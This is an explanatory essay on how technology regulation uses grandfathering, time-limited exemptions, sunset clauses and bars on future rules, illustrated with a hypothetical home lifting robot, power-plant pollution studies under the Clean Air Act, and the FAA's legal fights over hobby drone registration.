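# Grandfathering and time-limited exemptions in technology regulation

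## What grandfathering, carve-outs and sunset clauses do

A government that makes a new rule for a technology must also decide what to exempt and for how long. A *carve-out* is a provision that exempts a product, firm or activity from a rule. The most common carve-outs exempt products that people already own, or give new products a few years before the rule applies to them. Legislatures sometimes go further and forbid a regulator to make any rules on a subject. The economist Stavins points out in *Regulating By Vintage* that many American environmental policies set a unit's standard by its date of entry, so newer units face stricter limits. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) traces laws with built-in end dates back through the first Congresses to the colonial legislatures. Similar clauses now appear in laws on vehicles, drones, financial technology and artificial intelligence.

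### One robot, one rule

Suppose a company makes a robot that lifts frail people out of bed at home. By the end of 2029 it has put 10,000 of them into homes, and it sells another 500 a month. On 1 January 2030 a new safety rule takes effect, requiring every lifting robot to have a second brake that holds the patient if the first one fails. In 2031 the company releases a software update that lets the robot lift with no carer in the room, a use nobody had in mind when writing the brake rule.

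| Clause | The 10,000 robots from before 2030 | New robots in 2031 | Can the regulator make a rule on lifting with no carer present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carve-out | Second brake | Second brake | Yes |
| Grandfathering of robots already in use | No second brake, for as long as they last | Second brake | Yes |
| Two-year exemption for all lifting robots | Second brake from 1 January 2032 | Second brake from 1 January 2032 | Yes |
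| Ten-year bar on future rules, which the legislature passes just after the brake rule | Second brake | Second brake | No, until 2040 |
| Sunset clause that ends the brake rule on 1 January 2035 | Second brake until 2035, then optional unless the regulator renews the rule | The same | Yes |

Under grandfathering, at most 10,000 robots lack a second brake, and that number falls as machines wear out, though the clause doesn't set how fast. Under the two-year exemption, the number grows. At 500 a month the maker adds 12,000 robots, so 22,000 need a second brake on 1 January 2032. That is also when the maker has the most customers to point to if it wants more time. If the clause doesn't address those 12,000 robots, it leaves room to argue that they also existed before the deadline and should stay as they are.

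The bar on future rules does no visible harm in 2030, because every robot has its second brake. A year later, the regulator wants to require a carer in the room but has no power to do so. If the legislature had passed the bar a month before the brake rule, it would have blocked that rule too.

### The devices defined

*Grandfathering* is a carve-out for things that already existed on a stated date, called the *cut-off date*. The same things made later must comply. Economists use the term a little more widely. Stavins includes cases in which older units face a weaker standard instead of none, and Potts (2019), writing on power plants, bases it on the date of entry into the market. Grandfathering has no end date unless the drafter adds one. A *time-limited exemption* applies for a set period and can cover products not yet made.

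Either device normally gives *relief from existing rules*, which is permission not to follow named rules already in force. The regulator can still make new ones. A *bar on future rules* is a statute that forbids a regulator or a lower level of government from making or enforcing new rules on a subject. A *moratorium* is a bar that lasts for a stated period. In the United States, a federal bar on state rules works through *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law.

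A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised programme in which chosen firms test products under relaxed rules for a limited time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in June 2016. According to Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong's *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products*, the authority can waive or change one of its own rules for the length of a firm's test or, failing that, promise in writing not to take enforcement action. It cannot waive national or international law. Australia's financial regulator took a looser approach and let any firm that met set conditions test for twelve months unless the regulator objected. Philipsen and colleagues distinguish sandboxes from statutory experiments, in which a statute lets the executive depart from existing law. Both regulate a few firms more lightly than their competitors, so both can be challenged in court on grounds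 of equal treatment and legal certainty.

The legal scholar Ranchordás, in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, gives the fullest definition of the wider category, which she calls *experimental regulations*. They depart from existing law for a period fixed in advance, apply to a limited group or territory that the regulator picks on objective criteria, and end in an evaluation. Many exemptions meet the first two conditions but have no evaluation, so the regulator grants a favour and will learn little from it.

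### Sunsets on rules and sunsets on exemptions

A *sunset clause* ends a law, power or exemption on a stated date unless someone renews it. Ranchordás (2015), in *The Innovation State*, summarizes the formula as "a regulation expires unless…". This wording doesn't specify what expires, which leads to confusion.

A sunset clause ends either a rule or an exemption on a set date unless someone renews it, so "the bill has a five-year sunset" tells a reader very little without saying what ends. Congress banned certain assault weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the protection ended when Congress let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. An expiring exemption instead ends leniency. In March 2015 Palm Beach County, Florida, let Uber operate until September without paying county fees or following the local vehicle-for-hire rules, while officials considered changing those rules. If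 the county had then done nothing, the old rules would have applied again in October.

Gersen's account explains why it matters so much whether a sunset applies to a rule or to an exemption. Temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but passing anything through a legislature takes so much effort that this default often decides the outcome. A sunset on a rule puts that effort on the people who want protection, while a sunset on an exemption puts it on the firms that want leniency. When a moratorium expires, the regulator gets its power back but has no rule ready, and patients in the robot example would have to wait for one.

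Several related provisions are easy to mistake for a sunset clause. A duty to review is weaker. Under a 2011 British ministerial statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 22nd March 2011* (2011), ministers had to publish a review of a regulation within five years of its start. They might need to renew it to keep it in force only if it also had a sunset clause. A *conditional sunset* depends on something other than a fixed date. In *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, Gangur (2025) sorts these clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they leave. A *reopener* lets the regulator change or end an exemption early if a stated event occurs, whereas a conditional sunset takes effect automatically. The *renewal presumption* determines whether an exemption continues or ends if nobody proves anything at renewal.

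Postponing a rule's start date has much the same effect as a temporary exemption. If the legislature had written the brake rule in 2030 to start in 2032, the robots would have had the same two years without second brakes. Ranchordás distinguishes a *commencement clause*, which starts a rule on a set date, from a *sunrise clause*, which starts it only once stated conditions hold. Her example is a law that lets driverless cars work as taxis when they can pass certain road safety tests. She sees little difficulty where the condition is automatic or objective, and more where an official must use discretion to decide whether it has been met. If a safety rule depends on that kind of discretion and no official ever certifies that the condition holds, the postponement becomes a permanent exemption that no one voted for.

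### Why fast technology makes the choice hard

The usual starting point is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) reconstructs its argument. To avoid a technology's harms, a society must know that they exist or are coming while it can still change the technology. Early on, people can change the technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but changing the car also meant changing the other technologies that had grown up around it.

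*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and scale it up. A regulator therefore often finds out what is wrong with a product by allowing its release, including under an exemption, but every unit released makes the finding more expensive to act on. The result can be *lock-in*, in which an early rule or exemption has become costly or politically hard to change, whatever anyone has since learned.

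In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one respondent called the claim that law must lag behind technology an old argument that is "not universally true", and cited the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act as technology-neutral laws. This is a fair point about broadly worded rules, but it applies less to exemptions, which have to name a product, a date or a number, the kinds of details that go out of date.

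Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his thought, including his advice to keep several technical options open so that no one depends on a single technology. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that early in a technology's life, when Collingridge most wants it, nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. Croy also doubts that ignorance is ever so complete, since the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. Both points apply to drafting exemptions. An end date or a reopener takes only one sentence to write, but it leaves the firm less certain, and how much certainty is worth giving up depends on how new the product is.

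### The case for temporary rules, and the worry

The standard case, which Ranchordás makes, is that regulators who cannot predict what an innovation will do should make temporary rules, try them on a small scale and revise them on the evidence. Firms know more about their products than officials do, and they have more reason to share that knowledge if they must ask again. Portland, Oregon, let Uber and Lyft operate in 2015 under a four-month pilot, extended it, and after six months had recommendations for permanent rules, including on insurance and access for disabled people. Gersen adds that a second decision, made with more information, is more likely to be right than the first, and that a short term gives an overreaction to a new risk time to fade. These benefits depend on someone reviewing the evidence. Ranchordás concedes that American states passed many sunset clauses in the 1970s and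 1980s and then repeatedly reauthorised most of them. *Experimental regulations and regulatory sandboxes* adds that a badly designed trial leaves it unclear whether the lighter regime caused the results.

The standard objection to temporary laws comes from Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011), which argues for a presumption against them because each expiry date gives interest groups a reason to pay for legislators' attention and legislators a reason to keep them paying. Kysar quotes a lobbyist who would tell clients that a permanent tax break was unlikely, then win them a one-year extension and look like a hero. Congress repeatedly renewed the American tax credit for research over nearly three decades. Temporary provisions also prevent firms from planning. In its 2007 annual report, General Electric warned investors about a tax provision due to expire at the end of 2008, which Congress had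 already extended four times. Ranchordás describes a similar problem with American tax credits for renewable energy, which came up for renewal every three years although a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop.

Kysar's argument may apply only partly to safety exemptions, since most of her evidence is about tax. Fagan and Faure (2011) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars* that the argument is compelling for tax but that she applies it too broadly. She herself relaxes her presumption against temporary legislation for emergencies and experiments. Congress put end dates on many tax breaks to keep their official cost down, with no plan to learn anything, which makes them different from an exemption that ends in a real evaluation. Her concern about lobbying does apply to safety exemptions, though, and may be more serious there, because the robot maker has a large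 stake in renewal and will take part in the debate over it, while most patients won't.

### What "able to respond" means

A regulator is *able to respond* if it can learn of a new risk, has the legal power to act on it, and can act before the exposure is large. The first two requirements come from Collingridge's two conditions. The third is included because control is more expensive when it comes late.

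*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that policymakers must keep acquiring information about what AI systems can do and are likely to do next. An exemption that also lifts the duty to report accidents cuts off a source of that information. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments cannot wait for definitive proof of every risk, and should act on the best evidence, state what is uncertain and revise. Legal power is the simplest part to check, since a drafter can read the clause and see what the regulator could lawfully do at short notice about an unlisted danger.

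Exposure is the number of people or units the risk reaches by the time the regulator's action takes effect. For hardware, it can be calculated from the rate of shipments. If a new rule takes a year to make, the robot maker ships 6,000 more machines in the meantime. This calculation doesn't work for software, because the 2031 update can reach every connected robot overnight and a limit on sales would not slow it.

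### The drafting decisions in order

1. Decide whether existing products need an exemption at all.
2. Decide which rules the exemption reaches, and whether it gives relief from today's rules or bars future ones.
3. Define an existing product, with a cut-off date and a test for when a change turns it into a new one.
4. Decide how many units the exemption covers as well as how many years it lasts.
5. Set the term and the renewal presumption, including who has to prove what.
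6. State what happens on the last day, both to the firm and to the units it sold during the term.
7. List what the regulator may still do in the meantime, from demanding accident reports to using a reopener.

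## Deciding whether existing products should be exempt

The main economic reason for exempting existing products is that refitting them costs more than building the change into new ones. Adding a second brake to a lifting robot is cheapest at the factory. To add one to a robot in someone's bedroom, the maker has to send a technician, fit the brake into a frame that wasn't designed for it, and leave the patient without a lift during the work. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, adds two reasons that legislators often hear. It seems unfair to change the rules on people who relied on the old ones, and owners of existing products can organise against a rule more easily than future buyers can. In the 1960s, for example, California car owners defeated a plan to make them refit their cars with emission controls.

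Existing firms may support a strict rule that binds only newcomers, because it raises the cost of entering the market and so protects them from competition. Environmental groups often back strict standards for new plants because these look like progress, and legislators can impose the cost on factories that haven't been built yet. Stavins thinks these motives explain much of why such rules are so common. If a rule can't pass without an exemption, the exemption may be worth accepting, because a rule for new products alone is usually better than no rule. But that argument doesn't help decide how long the exemption should last.

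### The case against protecting anyone from new rules

Kaplow (1986) argues in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like other kinds of uncertainty. Nobody compensates a robot maker for misjudging demand or the price of motors, which suggests that nobody should compensate it for failing to anticipate a new safety rule either.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, summarizes the conclusions of Kaplow and later writers. They argue that grandfathering excuses firms from changes worth making and discourages them from preparing for new rules. For example, a maker that expects a rule requiring a second brake will leave space for one, while a maker that expects an exemption will not. They conclude that firms that want protection against legal change should buy insurance.

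The insurance point is the weakest of these. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argues that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable because a change in the law affects every insured firm at once. He concludes that the new standard should be somewhat milder than it would otherwise be, which supports softening the rule rather than exempting existing products.

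### When an exemption makes economic sense

Shavell's 2008 defence of grandfathering compares future costs and benefits, and he illustrates the comparison with numbers. The defence doesn't depend on fairness or insurance.

Suppose a firm buys a safety device before anyone knows how much damage an accident would do. The device cuts the chance of an accident to 7%. Later it turns out that an accident would cost $700,000, and that the best device for a harm of that size costs $20,000 and cuts the chance to 5%. A new firm should buy the better device. For the existing firm, though, switching would reduce expected harm from $49,000 to $35,000, a benefit of $14,000, which is less than the price of the new device. So the law should let the existing firm keep its old device and require new firms to use the better one.

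The answer changes if the harm rises to $900,000. The best device then costs $22,000 and cuts the risk to 4%. This reduces expected harm by $27,000, so the existing firm should refit as well.

With the practical costs added, the rule is to exempt an existing product when

C + T − S − M > (p₁ − p₂) × H

Here C is the price of the new precaution, T the cost of fitting it, S the resale value of the old one, and M the upkeep the firm saves by dropping the old one. On the right, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of an accident with the old and the new precaution, and H is the harm an accident would do. Shavell's examples show how easily the answer flips:

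| Situation | Net cost of switching | Expected harm avoided | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $700,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | Yes |
| Same, but the old device costs $9,000 to maintain | $11,000 | $14,000 | No |
| Same, but the old device resells for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | No |
| Harm of $900,000 | $22,000 | $27,000 | No |
| Same, but fitting the new device costs $8,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | Yes |
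| Same, but fitting during a renovation costs only $1,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 | No |

The argument applies only to precautions that last. Inspecting a tank for leaks costs the same this year whatever the firm did last year, so old and new firms should follow the same updated rule on inspections. Shavell counts staff training and record-keeping systems as durable if they stay useful. In the robot example, the second brake is durable equipment, so there is a real case for exempting old robots from that requirement. A rule that a carer must stay in the room governs conduct, so it should apply whatever the robot's age.

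The argument for exemption is also much stronger if the old product already has some protection. A factory with no smoke scrubber benefits as much from adding one as a new factory would, so the only remaining reason to exempt it is the extra cost of fitting a scrubber into an existing building. This matters for new technologies, which often reach the market before any rule exists. Shavell notes that legislatures often grandfather in this situation.

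Regulators also need to know what refitting would cost each firm, but they usually have only averages. Suppose an exemption is worthwhile when refitting costs more than $10,000, and the average firm's cost is $15,000. Exempting everyone would also exempt a firm that could have refitted for $5,000. Firms know their own refitting costs, so it seems reasonable to require any firm that asks for an exemption to provide the figures.

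An exemption that made sense at the start may stop making sense as old equipment gets more expensive to maintain and new equipment gets better. Shavell doubts that the unlimited exemption for old American power plants can be justified, a complaint that Nash and Revesz, among others, had already made. He would have set a time limit or required evidence for continuing it. He has no such objection to letting a house stand 30 feet from a road after a zoning rule sets the minimum at 50, because moving the house will never be cheap and the benefit, mostly a better view, won't grow much. But zoning rules on safety and health, such as those on sewer connections and safety fencing, often apply to existing buildings.

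### Where Kaplow's objection still holds

Shavell answers Kaplow by distinguishing strict liability from regulatory standards. He agrees with Kaplow that under strict liability, a firm pays for whatever harm it causes, so it will refit whenever refitting is worthwhile, and an exemption would only weaken its reasons to be careful. Under a regulatory standard, the regulator chooses the precaution, so in his view the firm can't plan badly for the future.

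That answer works well for smoke scrubbers but less well for software, where a rule may specify one safeguard and leave the rest of the design to the developer. Shavell concedes in a footnote that regulation doesn't control every kind of behaviour that affects risk, and that grandfathering could affect the rest. A developer who expects an exemption has less reason to build a product that is easy to correct later, which is the quality Collingridge most wanted in a new technology.

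Shavell is also sceptical of the common argument that firms won't invest if the rules might tighten. Some firms will stay out, but a firm that meets a standard doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so too many firms enter risky activities to begin with, and a little discouragement does no damage. This assumes that the new rules are well founded, and his model counts only harm and the cost of preventing it. If a product does a lot of good that its maker can't charge for, discouraging investment could be a real loss.

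An exemption also gives firms a reason to rush. Shavell points out that a firm that would have entered the market later may enter early to get exempt status. Suppose the legislature announces the brake rule six months before it takes effect, and the robot maker raises its output from 500 a month to 1,000. That puts an extra 3,000 robots without a second brake into homes, and under grandfathering they can stay there until they wear out. How much a firm can rush depends on how long its product takes to make. A software company can release a version in an afternoon, but coal boilers take years to plan and build, so their owners had little chance to beat the 1978 cut-off date for the main exemption from American pollution rules.

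### How rules for new products keep old ones in use

The economist Howard Gruenspecht showed in 1982 that a rule for new products can slow the rate at which old ones are scrapped. An owner scraps a broken car when the repair would cost more than it would add to the car's value. Suppose a car would sell for $1,500 in working order and $300 as scrap, and the repair costs $1,300. The repair would add only $1,200, so the owner scraps the car. If a new emission standard then makes new cars more expensive, some buyers turn to used cars, and the price of this one rises to $1,700. The repair now adds $1,400, so the owner fixes the car and it keeps polluting as before.

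Stavins reports Gruenspecht's estimate that the 1981 American emission standards cut new car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years. For the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher, although nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5% below the level expected without the standards, and hydrocarbons were 15% below. These increases were small and temporary because cars wear out fairly quickly. Gruenspecht also found that a $250 payment for scrapping a 15-year-old car would have done better than the standards alone.

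Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, and its size depends on how strongly owners respond to the value of their old cars. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* measured that response using American data on used car registrations and prices. A $1 change in the price of gasoline altered the number of fuel-efficient cars scrapped, relative to fuel-inefficient ones, by 18%.

When an exemption keeps an old product in use longer, the delay does harm only if the old product is more dangerous than its replacement would have been. That was true of cars, since each generation was cleaner. It may not be true of AI systems, because a newer system may have better safeguards but also be capable of more damage. Keeping an old chatbot in use longer might be safer. A drafter who wants to use Gruenspecht's argument against an exemption needs to know whether the newer products are safer.

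### What happened at American power plants

The best evidence comes from the Clean Air Act. The 1970 Act set national emission standards for new power plants and left existing ones to the states. Amendments in 1977 created New Source Review, a permit process that in practice made new coal plants install *scrubbers*, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. A scrubber for a fairly small, 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run, so exempt plants saved a lot of money.

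Congress expected the old coal plants exempted under the Clean Air Act to close on their own. They were expected to last about 30 years, and at a hearing Senator Howard Baker said that most of those already over twenty years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years". In 2018 more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running, and an article in Power Magazine has called the exemption the Act's "tragic flaw".

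To separate the effect of the exemption from boilers' naturally long lives, Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, compared boilers that were originally exempt from New Source Review with boilers that were not. They used data up to 2017 and adjusted for age, size, state sulphur limits and other differences. They found that exempt boilers ran for about 787 more hours a year and released more sulphur dioxide per hour. An exempt boiler's chance of surviving another year was 1.5 percentage points higher, a big difference given how few boilers retire each year. They estimate that without the exemption, the boilers they studied would have released 1.6 million tons less sulphur dioxide in 1998, out of 5.2 million. They put the damage from the extra pollution that year at $65 billion.

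These estimates depend heavily on the adjustments. In the raw data, exempt boilers ran less and retired more often than the others, as expected of older and smaller machines. Bialek and colleagues argue that any remaining error makes the effects look too small, because newer boilers were also more efficient. They also found weaker effects in states with their own strict sulphur limits, which suggests that local rules can prevent some of the damage from a national exemption if national law allows them.

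*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) models how owners decide when to scrap a boiler, what to replace it with and whether to install a scrubber. The model is fitted to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of them were exempt from the 1970 standards. When Heutel simulated ending the exemption that year, owners scrapped 350 more boilers almost at once, and by 1995 sulphur dioxide emissions were 60% lower than with the exemption in place.

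I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 60%.

Heutel modelled the rule as a tax on emissions per unit of fuel. When he taxed total emissions instead, so that owners could comply by running their boilers less, ending the exemption cut emissions by only about 5%. He considers the first version closer to the real rule, which limited pollution per unit of heat, but the large difference between the results shows that the effect of ending an exemption depends heavily on how firms can comply.

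Heutel also simulated a rule for new plants that was 10% stricter, with the exemption left in place. Owners kept exempt boilers longer, as Gruenspecht's theory predicts, because exempt status had become more valuable. Yet emissions were 10% lower by 1995. The new boilers that owners decided not to build would have burned coal, so the delay did less harm than expected.

Earlier studies are broadly consistent with this. Stavins reports that a study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Maloney and Brady, however, concluded that delayed retirement had hurt air quality. Stanton found that utilities ran their old plants more and their new plants less because the new plants' scrubbers were expensive to operate. Bushnell and Wolfram, whose results Heutel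 summarises, found that exempt plants spent less on capital equipment, with no effect on fuel efficiency or emissions. A major upgrade could end a plant's exemption, which gave owners a reason to avoid one. In commercial printing and paint manufacturing, though, Levinson found no significant difference in the age of equipment between states with and without such exemptions.

Together, the studies support the claims that exempting old power plants kept them running longer and that applying the rules to them would have cut pollution by an uncertain amount. They give much less support to the stronger claim that strict rules for new plants made pollution worse than weaker rules would have.

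### Comparing the replacement rate with the speed of the risk

A drafter can estimate how long an exemption will matter from the share of exempt products that owners replace each year. If owners replace 10% of the remaining products each year, 59 out of 100 are left after five years, and half are gone after about 6.6 years. If the new rule makes replacements more expensive and the rate falls to 7%, about 70 are left after five years, and half are gone after about 9.6 years.

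| Share replaced each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after | Total years of exempt use, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 35 | 6.6 years | 1,000 |
| 7% | 70 | 48 | 9.6 years | about 1,430 |

A drop of three percentage points adds more than 40% to the total time people spend exposed to exempt systems. Figures from Bialek and colleagues imply that owners retired slightly under 2% of coal boilers a year. At that rate, retiring half of them takes more than 30 years.

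An exemption is a serious mistake if the risk soon grows enough to make refitting worthwhile, because most of the exempt systems will still be in use. In Shavell's example, exempting the old device was right when an accident cost $700,000 and wrong when it cost $900,000. If the expected harm doubles every three years, it rises from the first figure to the second in about 13 months, when 89 of the 100 exempt systems are still in use. If it doubles every thirty years, the same rise takes nearly 11 years and only about 32 systems are left, so the exemption is a modest mistake.

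If the risk develops faster than old products are replaced, the drafter can still exempt old products from expensive hardware changes, but should set an end date and keep applying the conduct rules to everyone. Another option is to pay owners to retire old units, as in Gruenspecht's $250 scheme. Stavins suggests a third, a cap on total emissions with tradable permits covering both old and new plants, though this works only for harms that a regulator can measure and add up.

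Hospitals and public offices are likely to replace systems slowly, because changing one means retraining staff, moving records and often running a new procurement. An exemption for a diagnostic tool could easily last ten years or more. AI models can be replaced much faster. If users move half of their remaining systems to a newer model every six months, only about 6 of 100 are still on the old one after two years. Exempting the old model then hardly matters unless the exemption also covers its successors.

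A long-lived system may contain a short-lived model. A hospital, for example, might keep using a triage tool for years after the developer of the underlying model has released newer ones. This matters for any law that exempts systems already in use, as the EU AI Act does for some. The calculation should then use the rate at which the hospital replaces its tool, however often the developer releases new models.

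## Choosing between relief from today's rules and a bar on future rules

After deciding that some products deserve an exemption, a drafter has to decide which rules it covers. Shavell's test compares the cost of refitting with the harm it avoids, so it requires estimates of both, which nobody can make for a rule that doesn't exist yet. A legislature can roughly judge the protection it gives up by granting relief from existing rules, but if it bars future rules, it has to guess about dangers that may not have appeared.

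### Four kinds of exemption

The last column of the table returns to the lifting robot and the 2031 update that lets it work with no carer in the room.

| Type | Effect on the firm | What the regulator may do about a new risk | Can it require a carer in 2031? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from named rules now in force | Ignores the listed rules and follows all others | Write a new rule and, unless the relief has a guaranteed term, withdraw the relief | Yes, though the robots may lack a second brake |
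| Freeze of the rules as they stood on a date | Follows the rules of that date and no later ones | Enforce the old rules, and write new ones that bind only products outside the freeze | Only for robots outside the freeze |
| Bar on future rules | Follows existing rules, with no new ones to come | Enforce old rules if they happen to fit, or ask the legislature for power | No |
| Relief and a bar together | Ignores the listed rules, with no new ones to come | Use any general safety power the statute leaves, or ask the legislature | No, and the robots may also lack a second brake |

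Regulatory sandboxes normally give relief from named rules. The SANDBOX Act, a US Senate bill, would do the same by letting AI firms apply for waivers. Some oil and mining contracts contain a freeze, in which a government promises a foreign investor that later laws won't apply to the project. Congress has barred new rules on the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft and has considered barring state AI laws.

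A legislature can easily freeze the rules for existing products by accident. Suppose it wants to exempt the 10,000 old robots from section 12, which requires a second brake. If the clause reads "section 12 does not apply to robots in use before 1 January 2030", the regulator can still require a carer for those robots in 2031. If it uses the more modest-sounding "robots in use before 1 January 2030 remain subject to the law then in force", the exemption also covers the carer rule and every later rule.

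### What Congress gave drones in 2012

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which became law on 14 February 2012, contained both relief from existing rules and a bar on future ones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had no general rules for small drones at the time.

Section 333 dealt with drones that seemed safe enough to fly before those rules were ready. The government had to consider their size, weight, speed and distance from airports, and decide whether they needed the usual certificates. If it found that some could fly safely, it had to set requirements for them. In practice, businesses petitioned for exemptions one at a time, and each exemption came with conditions.

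Section 336 covered model aircraft, meaning drones that people fly for fun and within sight. It forbade the FAA to make any new rule about a model aircraft that met five conditions. *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018) sets them out. The owner had to fly the aircraft strictly as a hobby, follow the safety guidelines and programme of a nationwide community organisation, keep its weight to 55 pounds unless such an organisation had certified it, give way to manned aircraft, and tell the airport before flying within five miles of one. The bar had no end date, but section 336(b) preserved the FAA's power to take enforcement action against anyone who endangered the airspace.

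In 2012 the bar on future rules looked like a small concession. The FAA had relied on voluntary guidelines for model aircraft since 1981, and Congress was largely writing that practice into law. The agency also thought it had kept a good deal of power. The FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014) took the bar to cover only future rules specifically about model aircraft. A rule closing airspace to all aircraft would still bind hobbyists, but a new certification rule for drones might not. The FAA expected to decide rule by rule whether hobbyists were covered.

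### Taylor v. Huerta

By 2015 hobby drones had become a mass-market product. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) estimated that Americans flew 200,000 model aircraft in 2014, when the agency received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights. The FAA expected sales of 1.6 million in 2015, about half of them in the last three months. The rule, published on 16 December, required hobbyists to register online, pay $5 and mark their drones with a number. It took effect five days later, and anyone who ignored it risked fines and up to three years in prison.

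Several commenters warned that section 336 forbade the plan. The FAA answered that hobbyists already had a duty to register, because federal law had long required owners to register an aircraft before flying it, and the 2012 act itself classed model aircraft as aircraft. On this view, the FAA had simply chosen not to enforce the duty against hobbyists. It was now ending that leniency and offering an online form that was easier than the old paper one.

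John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, filed his petition, *Taylor v FAA* (2015), on 24 December and argued the case himself. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for him on 19 May 2017. Kavanaugh (2017), in *Taylor v. Huerta*, wrote that "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler." The FAA had never before applied the registration duty to model aircraft. Its rule also created a new process, a fee and criminal penalties for people who previously had no obligations to the agency, so it was a new rule about model aircraft whatever the FAA called it. The FAA also argued that registration served the act's general aim of improving aviation safety. Kavanaugh accepted that it might, but held that a general aim could not override a specific ban, which only Congress could lift.

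The safety exception in section 336(b) didn't help the FAA either. Kavanaugh noted in a footnote that it was "tied to safety" and did not authorise the agency to enforce a registration requirement. So the FAA could pursue a hobbyist who had flown dangerously, but it couldn't use that power to make hobbyists identify themselves beforehand. Without registration, dangerous flyers are harder to find. A drafter who keeps enforcement powers in a bar on future rules should also keep the power to collect the information that enforcement needs.

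Taylor had also challenged an FAA notice that barred model aircraft from flying in the restricted zone around Washington. The court rejected this claim because he had filed it about two months late, and did not decide whether section 336 also forbade the notice.

### How long the FAA took to get its power back

Congress restored the registration rule 207 days after the ruling, which was quick by its own standards. It did so in section 1092 of the annual defence act, which President Trump signed on 12 December 2017 (Roberson, 2017, *New Drone Provisions Enacted Through National Defense Legislation*). The act also extended existing registrations for three years (FAA, 2022). Between the ruling and the act, the FAA offered to give hobbyists refunds and delete their records, as Unmanned Aerial reported.

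But the defence act restored only one rule. Section 336 still barred the FAA from writing new rules for protected drones until Congress repealed the section on 5 October 2018. The FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft; Withdrawal* (2019) then cancelled the agency's 2014 interpretation of the repealed section.

The table lists these dates with the number of drones. The fleet sizes are FAA estimates, one from the 2015 rule, one from a later FAA forecast, and one reported by JD Supra. The registration counts come from *Here's How Many People Have Registered Their Drones* (Vanian, 2016), *Drone Registrations Are Still Soaring* (Vanian, 2017), and Commercial UAV News and Fortune (2018).

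| Date | Legal step | Drones at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2012 | Sections 333 and 336 become law | No estimate |
| 25 June 2014 | FAA publishes its reading of section 336 | 200,000 hobby drones in use in 2014 |
| 21 December 2015 | Registration rule takes effect | 181,000 hobby registrations by 6 January 2016 |
| 14 March 2017 | Court hears Taylor's case | 670,000 registrations of all kinds by January 2017 |
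| 19 May 2017 | Court strikes down the rule for model aircraft | 772,000 registered owners, including businesses; 1.1 million hobby drones in 2017 |
| 12 December 2017 | Congress restores registration | 878,000 hobby registrations in January 2018 |
| 5 October 2018 | Congress repeals section 336 | 1.2 million hobby drones in 2018 |

One hobbyist's registration can cover several drones, so the number of registrations doesn't match the number of drones. The FAA estimates that the hobby fleet grew about sixfold between 2014 and 2018, while Congress's 2012 bar on new FAA rules for model aircraft was in force. Congress repealed the bar two years and nearly ten months after the FAA first tried to make a rule.

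The 207 days without a valid rule may have done little damage, since registrations were much higher in January 2018 than when the court ruled. The later delay in requiring drones to identify themselves probably mattered more. The FAA now requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity and location while flying, which lets people on the ground link a drone to its owner. The FAA says it has fully enforced this rule only since 16 March 2024, more than five years after the repeal. The bar explains only part of that gap, because much of it was spent on ordinary rulemaking and giving people time to comply. But the agency could not impose such a rule on section 336 drones until the repeal, and by then there were over a million hobby drones to bring into compliance.

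### Why the FAA won the second case

Taylor also sued over the FAA's June 2016 general rule for small drones. Among other things, the rule required certified pilots and limited flights to daylight or twilight and to places where the operator could see the drone. It exempted model aircraft that met all five conditions in section 336 but applied to those that failed any of them. The same court upheld the rule on 6 July 2018.

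Garland relied on section 333, in which Congress directed the government to set requirements for drones that could fly safely. He held that this covered hobby drones outside the five conditions. So the provision that gave firms relief also gave the FAA the power to regulate. He also asked why Congress would have defined a protected group so carefully if the FAA had no power over model aircraft.

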